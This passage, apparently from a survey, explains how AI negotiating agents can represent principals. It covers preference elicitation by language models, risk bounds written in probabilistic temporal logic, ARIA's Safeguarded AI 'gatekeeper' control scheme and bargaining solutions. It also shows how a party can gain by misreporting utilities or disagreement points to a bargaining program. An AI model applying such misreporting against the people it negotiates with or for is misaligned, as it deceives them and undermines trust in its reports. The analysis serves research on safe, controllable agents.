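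The researchers then asked each person ten more randomly chosen questions. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. This rose to 93.6% when the researchers excluded answers of "too close to call" and allowed the weights a small margin of error, so most of the mistakes were on close choices. For the 13 people who had also explained their answers in writing, the researchers gave the answers and explanations to language models. The best model predicted 79.2% of the test answers, compared with 82.3% for the weights alone. This small sample gives no evidence that the explanations contained anything the weights had missed.

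Zilberstein and colleagues asked about results, such as deaths on the waiting list, because people care about those more directly than about which patient a formula puts first. The hospital's managers may also find it easier to compare the cost of backup power with the chance that a ward loses its supply than to compare 60% of a battery with 80%. Engineers can then work out what each share of the battery would lead to.

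The study used additive weights partly because unrestricted preferences take too much communication to learn. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that finding the best result for just two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of measures, even if everyone agrees that more of each measure is better.

### Interviews by language models

Forty questions are too many for someone selling a bicycle. Anthropic used short interviews in Project Deal, but these produced no numbers to check. After similar chats in Project Swap, the agents ranked only 61% of pairs of books correctly.

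Soumalias and colleagues combine free text with numbers. A student describes what she wants once, a language model answers comparison questions on her behalf, and a program fits a numerical model to the answers. In simulations, the language model's answers were right more than 71% of the time, and students got timetables worth 19.3% more to them than with the Course Match form alone. Having students answer 20 questions themselves, in addition to the form, raised the value by only 14.2%. The language model can help despite its mistakes because it can answer far more questions than a student would, and the fitting method allows for errors.

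*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) turns conversations into XOR bids. One design asks the bidder an open question and then estimates values for bundles it hasn't asked about. It cuts each estimate by 25% to avoid bidding more than the bidder would pay. The best design got close to the most valuable allocation with up to five times fewer questions than a classical method.

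Language models also played the people in both studies. The simulated students wrote their descriptions from a full list of their own utilities, but a real student may leave out what matters most. Similarly, nobody told the agent in Project Deal that its principal already owned that snowboard.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks its uncertainty about the person's preferences during the interview. The program holds 200 possible sets of weights and adjusts the probability of each after every answer, including free-text remarks. It then asks the question expected to do most to settle the ranking of the options. The person can also state hard rules, which exclude every option that breaks them, and soft rules, which only count against such options. If the person raises a concern that none of the existing weights covers, the program can add a new one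 during the conversation.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the program on simulated investors choosing portfolios. After a few questions, its recommendations were better than those of language models alone, but mixing question types made its later results less stable. Real investors may be harder to interview. Still, a person can read and correct the program's weights and rules, which is difficult when they exist only inside a language model.

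### Checking the translation

A language model asked to put numbers on someone's preferences may give different numbers when the question is asked differently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking for the same information in two ways. They asked for the most a person would pay for each item, and how far one item's price would have to change before the person no longer cared which of two items they got. If the person would pay at most $120 for one hotel room and $100 for another, and both have the same price, the second should need a $20 discount to be equally appealing.

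Ford and colleagues averaged 15 answers to each question and looked for a single set of values that fitted all the averages. For flights and apartments, the best fit was off by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price, depending on the model. For hotels, where the questions had a different structure, it was off by 18.9% to 44.9%. In 2.1% to 12.5% of the comparisons, the two ways of asking clearly favoured different choices. More averaging wouldn't remove these conflicts, because they come from the questions. People are inconsistent about prices too, and the study didn't compare the models with people or test which answers were closer to what a person wanted. Still, when a model values two deals almost equally, a designer should ask the principal rather than trust the model's numbers.

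Language models also fill gaps in their information about a person with assumptions. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models someone's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles that person would prefer. The ranking often didn't settle the question. The models almost always chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. Their answers rarely disclosed the assumption.

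A model that took the same shortcut with the hospital's CP-net might put share first and wrongly choose 80E over 60N. Hosseini and colleagues found that offering "not enough information" as an answer helped with some tasks, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the information was sufficient. An ordinary program can work out exactly which comparisons follow from a net as small as the hospital's, so there is no need to ask a language model.

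An obvious safeguard is to describe the inferred preferences in words and let the person correct them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. After each choice, one group saw three preferences the program had inferred, such as a love of emotional films, and could remove any that were wrong. Another group could adjust each inferred preference on a five-step scale.

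With moral dilemmas, removing wrong inferences made predictions of people's other choices 4.5 percentage points more accurate, and adjusting them added 2.3 points. With films, adjusting added 2.6 points but removing had no detectable benefit. But the people who had removed inferences about films still clearly preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes. A principal's approval is therefore weak evidence that a summary is accurate. It is better to also hold back a few questions to test the summary. For example, the hospital's managers could choose between 60N and 80E without seeing H's prediction, and the designer could then check whether the prediction was correct.

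### Preferences that are still forming

These methods assume that the principal already has preferences to write down. *I Want It That Way* (2023) cites substantial research suggesting that people form preferences while they are deciding. A manager who has never thought about what a night job is worth can still answer a question about it, but might answer differently if the question were worded another way. Negotiation makes this harder because each side learns of facts and options it hadn't considered.

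Agents currently cope badly with preferences that change or come to light during a task. *AcCoRD* (2026) tested five models as assistants to simulated users with such preferences. Even the strongest models achieved a perfect outcome less than 30% of the time. They had most difficulty with preferences that emerged only when something triggered them.

In the heart study, weights learned from about 40 answers predicted most of the next ten, which suggests that people don't just make up their preferences on the spot. The participants may have formed their views while answering those 40 questions, but views formed by comparing many cases are probably more worth writing down than first impressions.

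Where a principal has no settled view, the designer can leave the preference unspecified. A partial order, such as a CP-net, records only the comparisons the principal is sure of. H could accept 80N immediately, because the hospital's net ranks it above every other deal, but it would have to consult its principal before giving up share for better timing. Consultation takes time, and a rule that selects a deal from both sides' utilities can't work with missing comparisons.

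An agent can often compare deals even when it has only a range for what something is worth. Suppose the hospital says only that a night job is worth between 5 and 30 points. Then 40N is worth between 25 and 50, and 60E is worth 50, so 60E is at least as good and H doesn't need to ask. The deal 60N is worth between 55 and 80, and 80E is worth 60, so H needs to ask only if it has to choose between those two. Both are far better than no deal, which is worth 20. For larger problems, *Preference Construction* (2025) describes sampling many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and counting how many favour each option.

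Nobody has settled how to choose a fair deal when both sides' preferences are only partly known. Ammann lists this as an open challenge in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA. Another is helping groups deliberate about the risks they will accept.

Preferences can also change during the talks, so the principal should be able to revise the written statement until a deal becomes binding. If the hospital learns that one of its generators will be out for repair that night, its managers can raise the value they assign to a larger share, and H can bargain from the new version. Only the principal should be able to revise the statement, because otherwise D could talk H into lowering its demands. Keeping the old versions, with a reason for each change, lets the hospital check later whether it changed its mind because of new facts or because D kept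 pressing.

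## Writing down acceptable risk

The hospital's table of utilities has no entry for a power cut. Its managers could add a penalty of, say, 5,000 points, multiplied by the probability of a power cut under each deal. If engineers put that probability at 0.0015 under 60E and 0.0009 under 40N, the expected penalty is 7.5 points for 60E and 4.5 for 40N. H would still choose 60E, the riskier deal, because it scores 42.5 to 40N's 35.5. A much larger penalty would make H choose 40N, but D could reverse that by adding something the hospital values to 60E. To stop H from trading away patients' safety, the hospital sets a limit on risk separately from its utilities.

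Many pre-release reviews of AI systems block a system if it fails a single critical check. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) model these checks as a minimum standard for each stakeholder. Reviewers then only have to say whether a proposal is acceptable, and nobody has to compare one party's utility with another's.

A hard limit also has a drawback, because H must refuse a deal with a risk of 0.00101, however good its other terms, but may accept one with a risk of 0.00099. Below the limit, the ordinary utilities apply, so the hospital can still prefer safer deals to riskier ones.

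### The four parts of a risk bound

A risk bound needs an event, a period, a probability and a model for calculating that probability. For the hospital, the event is a ward going without electricity for more than ten seconds. Without the ten-second threshold, the brief gap while a generator starts would count as an interruption. The period is the 12 hours from 7 p.m., and the probability is at most 0.001.

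The model describes how often the grid fails, how fast the battery drains and how much power the computing job draws. The figure of 0.0009 for 40N depends on these assumptions, and an engineer who makes different ones will get a different figure for the same deal. The model is easy to leave out because a probability looks complete without it.

Engineers can write the bound in probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for the chance that something happens over time:

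P≤0.001 [ F≤12 interrupted ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The probability that the statement in brackets comes true |
| ≤0.001 | This probability must be at most 1 in 1,000 |
| F | "Eventually": at some point in the future |
| ≤12 | Within 12 units of time, here hours |
| interrupted | The event, as defined above |

The whole formula is either true or false of a model. PRISM is a program that checks such formulas. *The P operator*, part of its manual, explains that the time limit counts steps in some models and elapsed time in others, so the parties have to agree that one step is one hour. Replacing "≤0.001" with "=?" makes PRISM return the probability, which shows how close a deal comes to the 0.001 limit.

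Other symbols can remove ambiguities in ordinary promises. D's earlier offer to keep 60% for the hospital "until the job's done" left it unclear whether the promise would lapse at that point. PRISM has the symbols U for "until" and G for "always", so a promise written with U requires D to keep the reserve only until the job ends, while one written with G≤12 requires D to keep it for all 12 hours.

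To calculate a probability, a program needs a model such as a Markov chain, which moves between states with fixed probabilities. The *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) describes the basic method of putting the probabilities of moving between states in a matrix and raising it to the power of the number of steps. The simplest model of the hospital has two states, powered and interrupted. If the chance of moving from powered to interrupted is 0.000075 each hour, the chance that the power stays on through the 12-hour night is 0.999925¹², or about 0.9991. The risk is therefore 0.0009, the engineers' figure for 40N. A realistic model would have many more states, to represent the grid, the battery's charge and the progress of the job.

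Few hospital managers could write such a formula. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logic, to probabilistic requirements. A manager could write, "The battery shall with probability >= 0.999 for 12 hours satisfy hospital_powered." The researchers tried the extended tool on more than 300 requirements from research and industry and found it could express a wide range of them.

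Mavridou and colleagues also had to decide which part of a sentence the probability should apply to. Suppose a contract requires that if the grid fails, the battery will keep the hospital powered, with a probability of at least 0.99. If the 0.99 applies to the whole sentence and the grid fails on only one night in 200, a battery that never works meets the requirement, because it isn't needed on the other 99.5% of nights. They therefore apply the probability only to what must happen once the condition is met, so the battery must work in at least 99% of grid failures.

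### Checking the six deals

The hospital's engineers calculate a risk for each deal, and H compares it with the bound.

| Deal | Chance of an interruption | Within the bound? | Utility to the hospital | Utility to the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40E | 0.004 | No | 20 | 90 |
| 40N | 0.0009 | Yes | 40 | 85 |
| 60E | 0.0015 | No | 50 | 70 |
| 60N | 0.0003 | Yes | 70 | 40 |
| 80E | 0.0008 | Yes | 60 | 50 |
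| 80N | 0.0001 | Yes | 80 | 20 |

The bound removes 40E and 60E. The data centre loses its favourite deal, 40E, but its second choice, 40N, is just inside the limit.

The limit covers a single night. A risk of exactly 0.001 a night grows to about 31% over a year if the nights are independent, since 0.999³⁶⁵ is about 0.69. To keep the risk for the whole year at 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need a nightly limit of about 0.0000027, which none of the six deals meets. A principal who expects to repeat a deal should therefore also set a limit for the longer period, and one who signs several deals that could cause the same harm should also limit their combined risk.

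### Doing nothing, and the size of the harm

If the hospital's own backup power were even less reliable than 60E, H would be foolish to refuse 60E for breaking the bound. An absolute limit makes sense only if the outcome without a deal also meets it. Suppose it does, with a risk of 0.0005. The hospital could then set its limit relative to this baseline, for example by requiring that a deal add no more than 0.0002. That would rule out 40N, which adds 0.0004, and 80E, which adds 0.0003. It would allow 60N and 80N, which are safer than no deal.

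Comparing totals can hide harm that the deal causes. The risk is 0.0003 with 60N and 0.0005 without a deal, but the interruptions might fall on different nights. If the hospital's own equipment would have worked on every night when the shared battery fails, the deal causes an interruption with probability 0.0003, even though it prevents more than it causes. The original thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme includes a stricter kind of bound, which limits the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

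Relative bounds also have a weakness, because a bad baseline makes them lenient. If a hospital neglects its generators, its risk is already high without a deal, so a dangerous deal can add little to that risk and stay within the bound. The hospital can avoid this by setting both an absolute and a relative limit.

A single probability also doesn't distinguish an interruption in one ward from an interruption in the whole hospital. Nuclear and aviation engineers account for scale with F-N curves, which ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals suggests adapting for high-stakes AI. An F-N curve shows the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart, and a system passes only if its curve stays below the limit everywhere. Under some limits, accidents ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so one accident that kills 100 people counts roughly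 the same as ten that kill ten each. A steeper limit gives the single large accident more weight than the ten smaller ones.

The same method works for counting wards without power instead of deaths. Suppose the hospital allows one or more wards to lose power on at most 1 night in 1,000, and ten or more on at most 1 night in 20,000. One supply plan cuts off up to three wards on 9 nights in 10,000. Another cuts off the whole hospital, which has more than ten wards, on 3 nights in 10,000. The first plan meets both limits. The second fails despite having fewer interruptions, because it cuts off ten or more wards six times as often as the hospital allows.

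### Whose model counts

H and D may calculate different risks for the same deal. Suppose H calculates a risk of 0.0009 for 40N because the hospital's engineers assumed that the night job always finishes on time. D's model gives 0.0012 because the job sometimes overruns and keeps drawing on the battery. 40N then passes with H's figure but fails with D's.

The simplest rule is to use the worse figure. This is cautious if both sides report honestly, but both have a reason not to. The hospital prefers the other three permitted deals to 40N, so H would gain by exaggerating its risk. The data centre prefers 40N to those three, so D would gain by withholding its figure of 0.0012. The rule therefore needs a way for each side to inspect the other's model, or for a trusted expert to inspect both.

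H and D could also keep both figures and treat the risk as a range from 0.0009 to 0.0012. David Dalrymple (davidad) recommends ranges in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a plan for using very powerful AI under strict controls. Ranges, and more generally sets of probability distributions, separate chance from ignorance of the probabilities. A cautious user requires the bound to hold everywhere in the range. For a single deal this gives the same answer as using the worse figure, but the range also shows whether the disagreement affects the answer. If D's figures for 60N and 40E were 0.0004 and 0.005, H and D would still agree that 60N passes and 40E fails, and they could concentrate on 40N. A range can become useless if either party can widen it at will, because eventually no deal passes.

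The third option is to build one model together. In Dalrymple's plan, people and AI systems edit a shared model of the world piece by piece. The editing software, which is similar to programmers' version control, records who has reviewed each piece, where people defer to one another, and where they agree to disagree.

This would let H and D argue about how often the job overruns instead of about the total risk. Suppose both accept that the risk is 0.0009 on a night when the job finishes on time and 0.0039 when it overruns. D's figure of 0.0012 then implies that the job overruns on one night in ten, since 0.9 × 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.0039 = 0.0012. The deal meets the bound if the job overruns on no more than one night in 30, and the data centre's logs may show whether that is the case. H and D could also avoid the question by adding a term that requires the job to stop on time, which would bring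 the risk back to 0.0009.

A joint model takes the most work, and D may have to disclose operational details it would rather keep private. The effort is worthwhile when the choice of model decides whether an important deal is allowed, as it does for 40N. For the other deals, the worse figure is good enough.

### From the bargaining solver to ARIA's programme

Dalrymple's plan, online by December 2022, also brought bargaining over such matters into AI safety. AI systems first help people express what they want in the formal language of the shared model. Other systems search for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes. A "bargaining solver" then calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder and uses a bargaining solution to pick a Pareto-efficient one. The stakeholders review the result and vote on whether to deploy it.

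Dalrymple later developed these ideas into Safeguarded AI, ARIA's £59 million programme. Its original aim was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would let another AI act only if they could prove it met a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. This left open who should choose the limit. The October 2024 funding call offered £3.4 million for work on that and other social questions. The work it sought included ways for groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where their goals and risk tolerances can't be reconciled.

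ARIA chose six teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law, private verification of safety, and public deliberation about specifications. Markus Brill's team, whose work is closest to the bargaining solver, studies how to combine different people's safety preferences. It draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and other collective decisions.

Choo and colleagues consider a fixed list of options and several stakeholders, each with a minimum standard, and look for a lottery over the options that everyone accepts. In one of their examples, each of three options is unacceptable to one of three stakeholders. A lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders average scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, just above their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3. Their algorithm uses only answers to yes-or-no questions to find such a lottery or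 prove that none exists. If none exists, the stakeholders should stop looking for a compromise and add better options to the list.

The hospital's bound, though carefully written, is ambiguous when applied to lotteries. If H and D toss a coin between 60E and 60N, the risk before the toss is the average of 0.0015 and 0.0003, which is 0.0009. The lottery meets the bound although 60E doesn't. But if the coin picks 60E, the hospital faces a night with a risk of 0.0015. The hospital has to specify whether the bound applies before or after the toss, and if it wants to avoid such nights, it should apply the bound after.

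Larger groups can't always expect everyone to agree. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), another result of the ARIA project, examines which options a society should permit in that case. A simple majority threshold can permit something that is terrible for a minority. The researchers tested this threshold on 319 cases in which people had judged AI answers to ethical questions. In 50 of them, it permitted an answer that a minority could have blocked if groups had veto power in proportion to their size. But a proportional veto alone permits too much. In 52 of the cases, it permitted an answer that fewer than half the people approved.

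Dong and colleagues therefore propose a veto that grows stronger as approval falls. Suppose 80 out of 100 people approve an option and 20 object. Dividing 20 by 80 gives 25%, so the objectors can block the option if they all rank more than 75% of the options above it. If the objectors outnumber the supporters, they can always block it. This rule avoided both kinds of failure in all five datasets tested. The analysis assumes that people report their views truthfully, but a negotiator may have good reason not to.

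When people disagree only about a number, they can take the median, one of the methods that Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) discuss in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. If five managers want limits of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, the median is 0.001. The strictest manager can't lower it by asking for zero. But this limit is higher than the two strictest managers wanted, whereas the approach of Choo and colleagues would satisfy all five.

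Brill's project has also supported *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats two methods of training AI on human preferences as voting rules. These papers are useful theory but still some way from Dalrymple's solver. Choo and colleagues take each stakeholder's standard as fixed, Dong and colleagues count approvals and rankings, and neither group has parties bargain over the risk bounds themselves.

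The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI was advancing faster than he had expected, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part and put more money into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In May 2026 Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan, which concentrates on making society more resilient and no longer depends on timely international agreement to use gatekeepers. ARIA has also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

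Bargaining over risk remained one of the plan's open challenges after the change. Ammann also describes specifications as claims in probabilistic temporal logic, such as a limit set relative to doing nothing.

### Harms that are hard to specify

Power cuts are unusually easy to define and count. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2022 plan objects that people's heads contain no formal specification of what they want, so they would have to judge any proposed specification informally. The commenter adds that people do this badly even when the specification is only a few hundred lines long, and asks why we shouldn't use their informal judgement directly.

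Dalrymple replies that informal judgement varies between people and in the same person from one occasion to the next. He wants to formalise only conditions strict enough to limit some of the worst outcomes, not everything people value. He compares these conditions to laws, which have reduced harm by drawing clear lines without defining a good life. The comparison supports written limits, but courts still have to interpret words in laws such as "reasonable". H can't consult a judge mid-negotiation, so it needs an event that a meter can detect or a person it can ask.

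Even a well-defined harm may not have a reliable probability. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the nightly risk is below 0.001, the hospital would need about 3,000 nights in a row without an interruption, or more than eight years. Engineers can do better by combining failure records for grids, batteries and switches from many sites. But nobody has such records for a new kind of AI system, and its behaviour may change with the next version.

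*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a political version of this objection. It argues that society has never agreed on how much AI risk to tolerate, which lets the technology's promoters set speculative thresholds that give only a "veneer of safety". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) agrees that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. It proposes a procedure for converting their varied wording into numerical limits and lists the evidence an auditor would need for each. This would make the limits easier to check, but it wouldn't show that the people exposed to the risk had accepted them.

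A designer can also limit something easier to measure than the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that companies can compare estimated risks with a threshold directly, as other industries do, or use the threshold to decide which AI capabilities should trigger precautions. Similarly, the hospital could have its engineers work out which battery charge keeps the risk below 0.001, then require D never to go below that charge. A meter can measure the charge every minute. The engineers still need a model to choose the minimum charge, but H and D don't have to argue about probabilities during the night.

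Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, try to avoid detailed models of the world. Stakeholders state only which outcomes they prefer, and a program uses these preferences to track accumulated risk. In a simplified driving simulation, programs that monitored this risk and intervened made traffic safer, even when only a few cars had them. Because this evidence comes from simulated traffic, a hospital would still need evidence from real equipment.

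Some harms are too vague to count, such as patients losing trust in the hospital if they learn that it shared its emergency battery with a data centre. Any probability would be a guess, and writing it in temporal logic would only make it look more reliable. The hospital would do better to forbid specific actions, such as letting the data centre use the reserve during an emergency, and to have a manager approve any deal that raises such concerns.

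## Choosing the rule that selects a deal

The hospital's risk bound leaves H and D with four deals. Switching from any one of them to another helps one side and hurts the other, so the parties need a rule, called a bargaining solution, to choose one. Kıbrıs (2008) writes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that economists use such rules to predict what bargainers will agree on, and that arbitrators can use them to decide what to recommend.

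### Four rules

The rules use each side's gain over the disagreement point. Both sides value no deal at 20, so 40N gives the hospital a gain of 40 − 20 = 20 and the data centre 85 − 20 = 65. In the formulas, h is the hospital's gain, d is the data centre's, and "min" means the smaller of two numbers.

| Rule | Selects the deal with the largest | Choice for H and D |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | h × d | 40N |
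| Utilitarian | h + d | 40N |
| Egalitarian | min(h, d) | 80E |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | min(h / best h, d / best d) | 80E |

"Best h" is the most the hospital could gain from any deal that leaves the data centre no worse off than no deal. Here it is 60, from 80N. The data centre's best gain is 65, from 40N.

| Deal | h | d | Product | Sum | Smaller gain | Smaller fraction of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
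| 40N | 20 | 65 | 1,300 | 85 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 60N | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 70 | 20 | 0.31 |
| 80E | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 70 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 80N | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The Nash rule selects the deal with the largest product of gains, so one side can gain less if the other's gain grows by a larger factor. Moving from 80E to 40N halves the hospital's gain but more than doubles the data centre's, so the product rises. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does the same after dividing each gain by the largest gain that side could get.

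The Nash rule's choice depends heavily on what the principals wrote down earlier. If the data centre had left out its 25-point interaction term, 40N would have given it a gain of only 40. The product would have dropped to 800, and the rule would have selected 80E. Without the risk bound, the rule would have selected 60E, with a product of 30 × 50 = 1,500.

### What separates the rules

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived his rule from four properties, or axioms:

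- **Efficiency:** no other available deal is better for both sides.
- **Symmetry:** if the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Scale invariance:** the choice stays the same if one side multiplies all its points by ten or adds 50 to each.
- **Contraction independence:** the choice stays the same if some of the other deals become unavailable.

Nash proved that only his rule has all four properties. The proof assumes that the parties can toss coins to choose between deals, which fills the gaps between the points on a graph of their gains. We can rescale each side's points so that the deal with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains adding up to more than 2, because some mix of it with the largest-product deal would have a product above 1. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose gains add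 up to at most 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require a gain of 1 each. By contraction independence, the choice stays the same when we return to the original set.

Contraction independence is the disputed axiom. D's engineers put the risk of 40N at 0.0012, so if the parties go by the worse figure, 40N drops out. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would not have selected 40N anyway, yet removing it makes 60N tie with 80E. This is because the data centre's best possible gain falls from 65 to 30, so the 20 it gets from 60N is now two-thirds of that maximum. This change is acceptable to someone who thinks lost hopes matter to fairness, but not to someone who thinks unchosen deals are irrelevant. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) weakens the axiom, but the resulting rules can return a wider set of outcomes than Nash's.

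As Kıbrıs explains, *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity axiom, under which extra deals can't hurt a party if the other side's best possible gain stays the same. The Nash rule lacks this property. Suppose the hospital relaxes its limit to 0.0015, which readmits 60E but not 40E. The Nash rule moves from 40N to 60E, and the data centre loses 15 points because the hospital became more flexible. But the Kalai-Smorodinsky guarantee also depends on coin tosses. With this short list of deals, that rule would move from 80E to 60E, and the hospital would lose 10 points.

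The egalitarian rule has a stronger monotonicity property, and the utilitarian rule has contraction independence, but neither rule is scale invariant. If the hospital tripled all its points, the utilitarian rule would select 80N, the hospital's favourite. The hospital and the data centre each made up their own scale, so they should use one of these rules only after converting their gains into a common unit, such as pounds.

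### Tossing a coin

H and D have ruled out lotteries, which makes a difference here. A lottery with a one-third chance of 40N and a two-thirds chance of 60N would give the hospital an average gain of 40, the same as 80E, and the data centre 35, which is 5 points more than 80E. With lotteries allowed, the Nash rule would select a 61% chance of 40N and a 39% chance of 60N, for average gains of 31.7 for the hospital and 47.5 for the data centre.

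In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) objects to rules that favour a lottery over every deal in it. By the standard axioms of decision theory, a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, so an arbitrator can't rationally prefer it to all of them. People may like a public coin toss because it treats them equally, but Peitler counts that as a benefit of the procedure. He cites the American Arbitration Association's claim that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

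Peitler favours the relative utilitarian rule, which divides each side's gain by its best possible gain and adds the results. For H and D, 40N scores 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, ahead of 60N at 1.14 and 80E at 1.13. The rule is scale invariant and selects 40N with or without lotteries.

### Bargaining without a central program

A trusted program could apply any of these rules, but there may be nobody to whom both parties would show their utilities. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. A later model, by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, treats alternating offers as a game in which two parties take turns proposing how to split a pie until one accepts. Each party values a slice in the next round at only a fraction of the same slice now, called the discount factor.

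Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, and call the first proposer's share x. If the responder refuses, it becomes the proposer and can get x in the next round, which is worth 0.9x now. The first proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − 0.9x, so x = 1/1.9 = 0.526.

The responder accepts its 0.474 at once. If the responder's discount factor were 0.8, the first proposer would get 0.714, because impatience weakens a bargainer. Kıbrıs reports that as both parties become more patient, the result approaches the Nash solution. A weighted version of the Nash rule can represent unequal bargaining power by using each party's weight as the exponent on its gain. If the weights add up to 1, any weight for the hospital from about 0.53 to 0.64 moves the choice from 40N to 80E.

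Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin used a concession protocol for choosing from a list of fixed deals, such as the four here, which can't be divided like a pie. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes the protocol. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. An agent may repeat its last proposal or replace it with one the other agent likes better. They agree when one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, and the talks fail if neither concedes.

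The economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested in 1930 who should concede. Each agent compares what it would lose by accepting the other's proposal with what it would lose if the talks failed:

willingness to risk conflict = (gain from own proposal − gain from the other's) / gain from own proposal.

The agent with the lower figure concedes. H opens with 80N and D with 40N, their favourites.

| H proposes | D proposes | H's willingness | D's willingness |
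|---|---|---|---|
| 80N | 40N | (60 − 20)/60 = 0.67 | (65 − 0)/65 = 1 |
| 60N | 40N | (50 − 20)/50 = 0.60 | (65 − 20)/65 = 0.69 |
| 80E | 40N | (40 − 20)/40 = 0.50 | (65 − 30)/65 = 0.54 |

H's figure is lower every time, so H concedes until it accepts 40N. Under Zeuthen's full strategy, an agent concedes enough that the other must move next. Neither 60N nor 80E would do that, so H could have gone straight to 40N.

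The result matches the Nash rule because an agent's willingness is lower exactly when its own proposal has the smaller product of gains. Endriss (2006) shows this with a few lines of algebra in *Bilateral Negotiation*. H's proposals had products of 0, 1,000 and 1,200, against 1,300 for D's.

The strategy can fail when the last two proposals have equal products. Both agents should then concede, but each would do better to hold out while the other concedes, and if both hold out they get nothing. A simpler protocol avoids this by having each agent submit one deal and adopting the one with the larger product. Both protocols require someone to know both sides' utilities.

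### What a party gains by lying

Nash assumed that each bargainer knows the other's preferences. If a program has to rely on what H and D report, one side can gain from small lies. Suppose H reports that 40N is worth 38 instead of 40. The product for 40N falls to 18 × 65 = 1,170, so the Nash rule selects 80E, and the hospital's true gain doubles from 20 to 40. If H reports 35 for 40N and 50 for 80E, the rule selects 60N and the hospital gains 50. In both cases the reported values rank the four deals in the hospital's true order, so checking them against that ranking would not expose the lies.

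H can also lie about the disagreement point. If it claims the hospital's own backup power is worth 23 instead of 20, the products are 17 × 65 = 1,105 for 40N and 37 × 30 = 1,110 for 80E, so 80E wins. But exaggerating is risky when both sides do it. If H claims 45 and D claims 55, H appears to reject 40N and D appears to reject everything else. They reach no deal, although three of the four deals would have left both better off.

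Negotiators can also gain by lying about their attitudes to risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that is joining the European Union and negotiating its tariff on EU goods. The country wants a high tariff and the EU a low one. If neither side minds risk, the Nash rule sets the tariff halfway along the possible range. If only the country is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it a third of the way up. The country therefore does better to hide its risk aversion, whatever the EU reports.

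Lies by both sides don't always lead to a bad result. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who divide several goods and may both misreport their utilities. The stable outcomes include the divisions they would reach by buying the goods at market prices with equal budgets.

Agents may also lie about which tasks they have. In an example from Endriss's lectures, Ann and Bob each have a letter for an address 2 km up one road and another for an address 1 km up a different road. Alone, each would walk 6 km there and back. If they share the work, whoever takes the far road saves 2 km and the other saves 4 km, so they toss a coin and each expects to save 3 km. If Bob hides his letter for the near address, taking the far road would appear to save him nothing, so the Nash rule gives him the near road. He delivers the hidden letter on the way and saves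 4 km instead of an expected 3 km.

In *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein identified the kinds of task in which agents can gain from such lies. They proved that if agents use all-or-nothing deals, no agent gains by lying in "concave" domains, where an extra task never adds more work to a longer list than to a shorter one. In a broader class of domains, an agent can often gain by inventing a decoy task.

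Peitler describes a game in which the parties check each other's claims. Each party proposes a deal and states what fraction of its best possible gain each party would get from it. If the proposals differ, the one whose fractions have the highest total goes to a vote. A party that thinks its own fraction is inflated can reject the deal and receive the stated value instead, leaving the others with their disagreement payoffs. The game works even if the arbitrator doesn't know the parties' utilities, but the parties have to know one another's.

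### What no rule can guarantee

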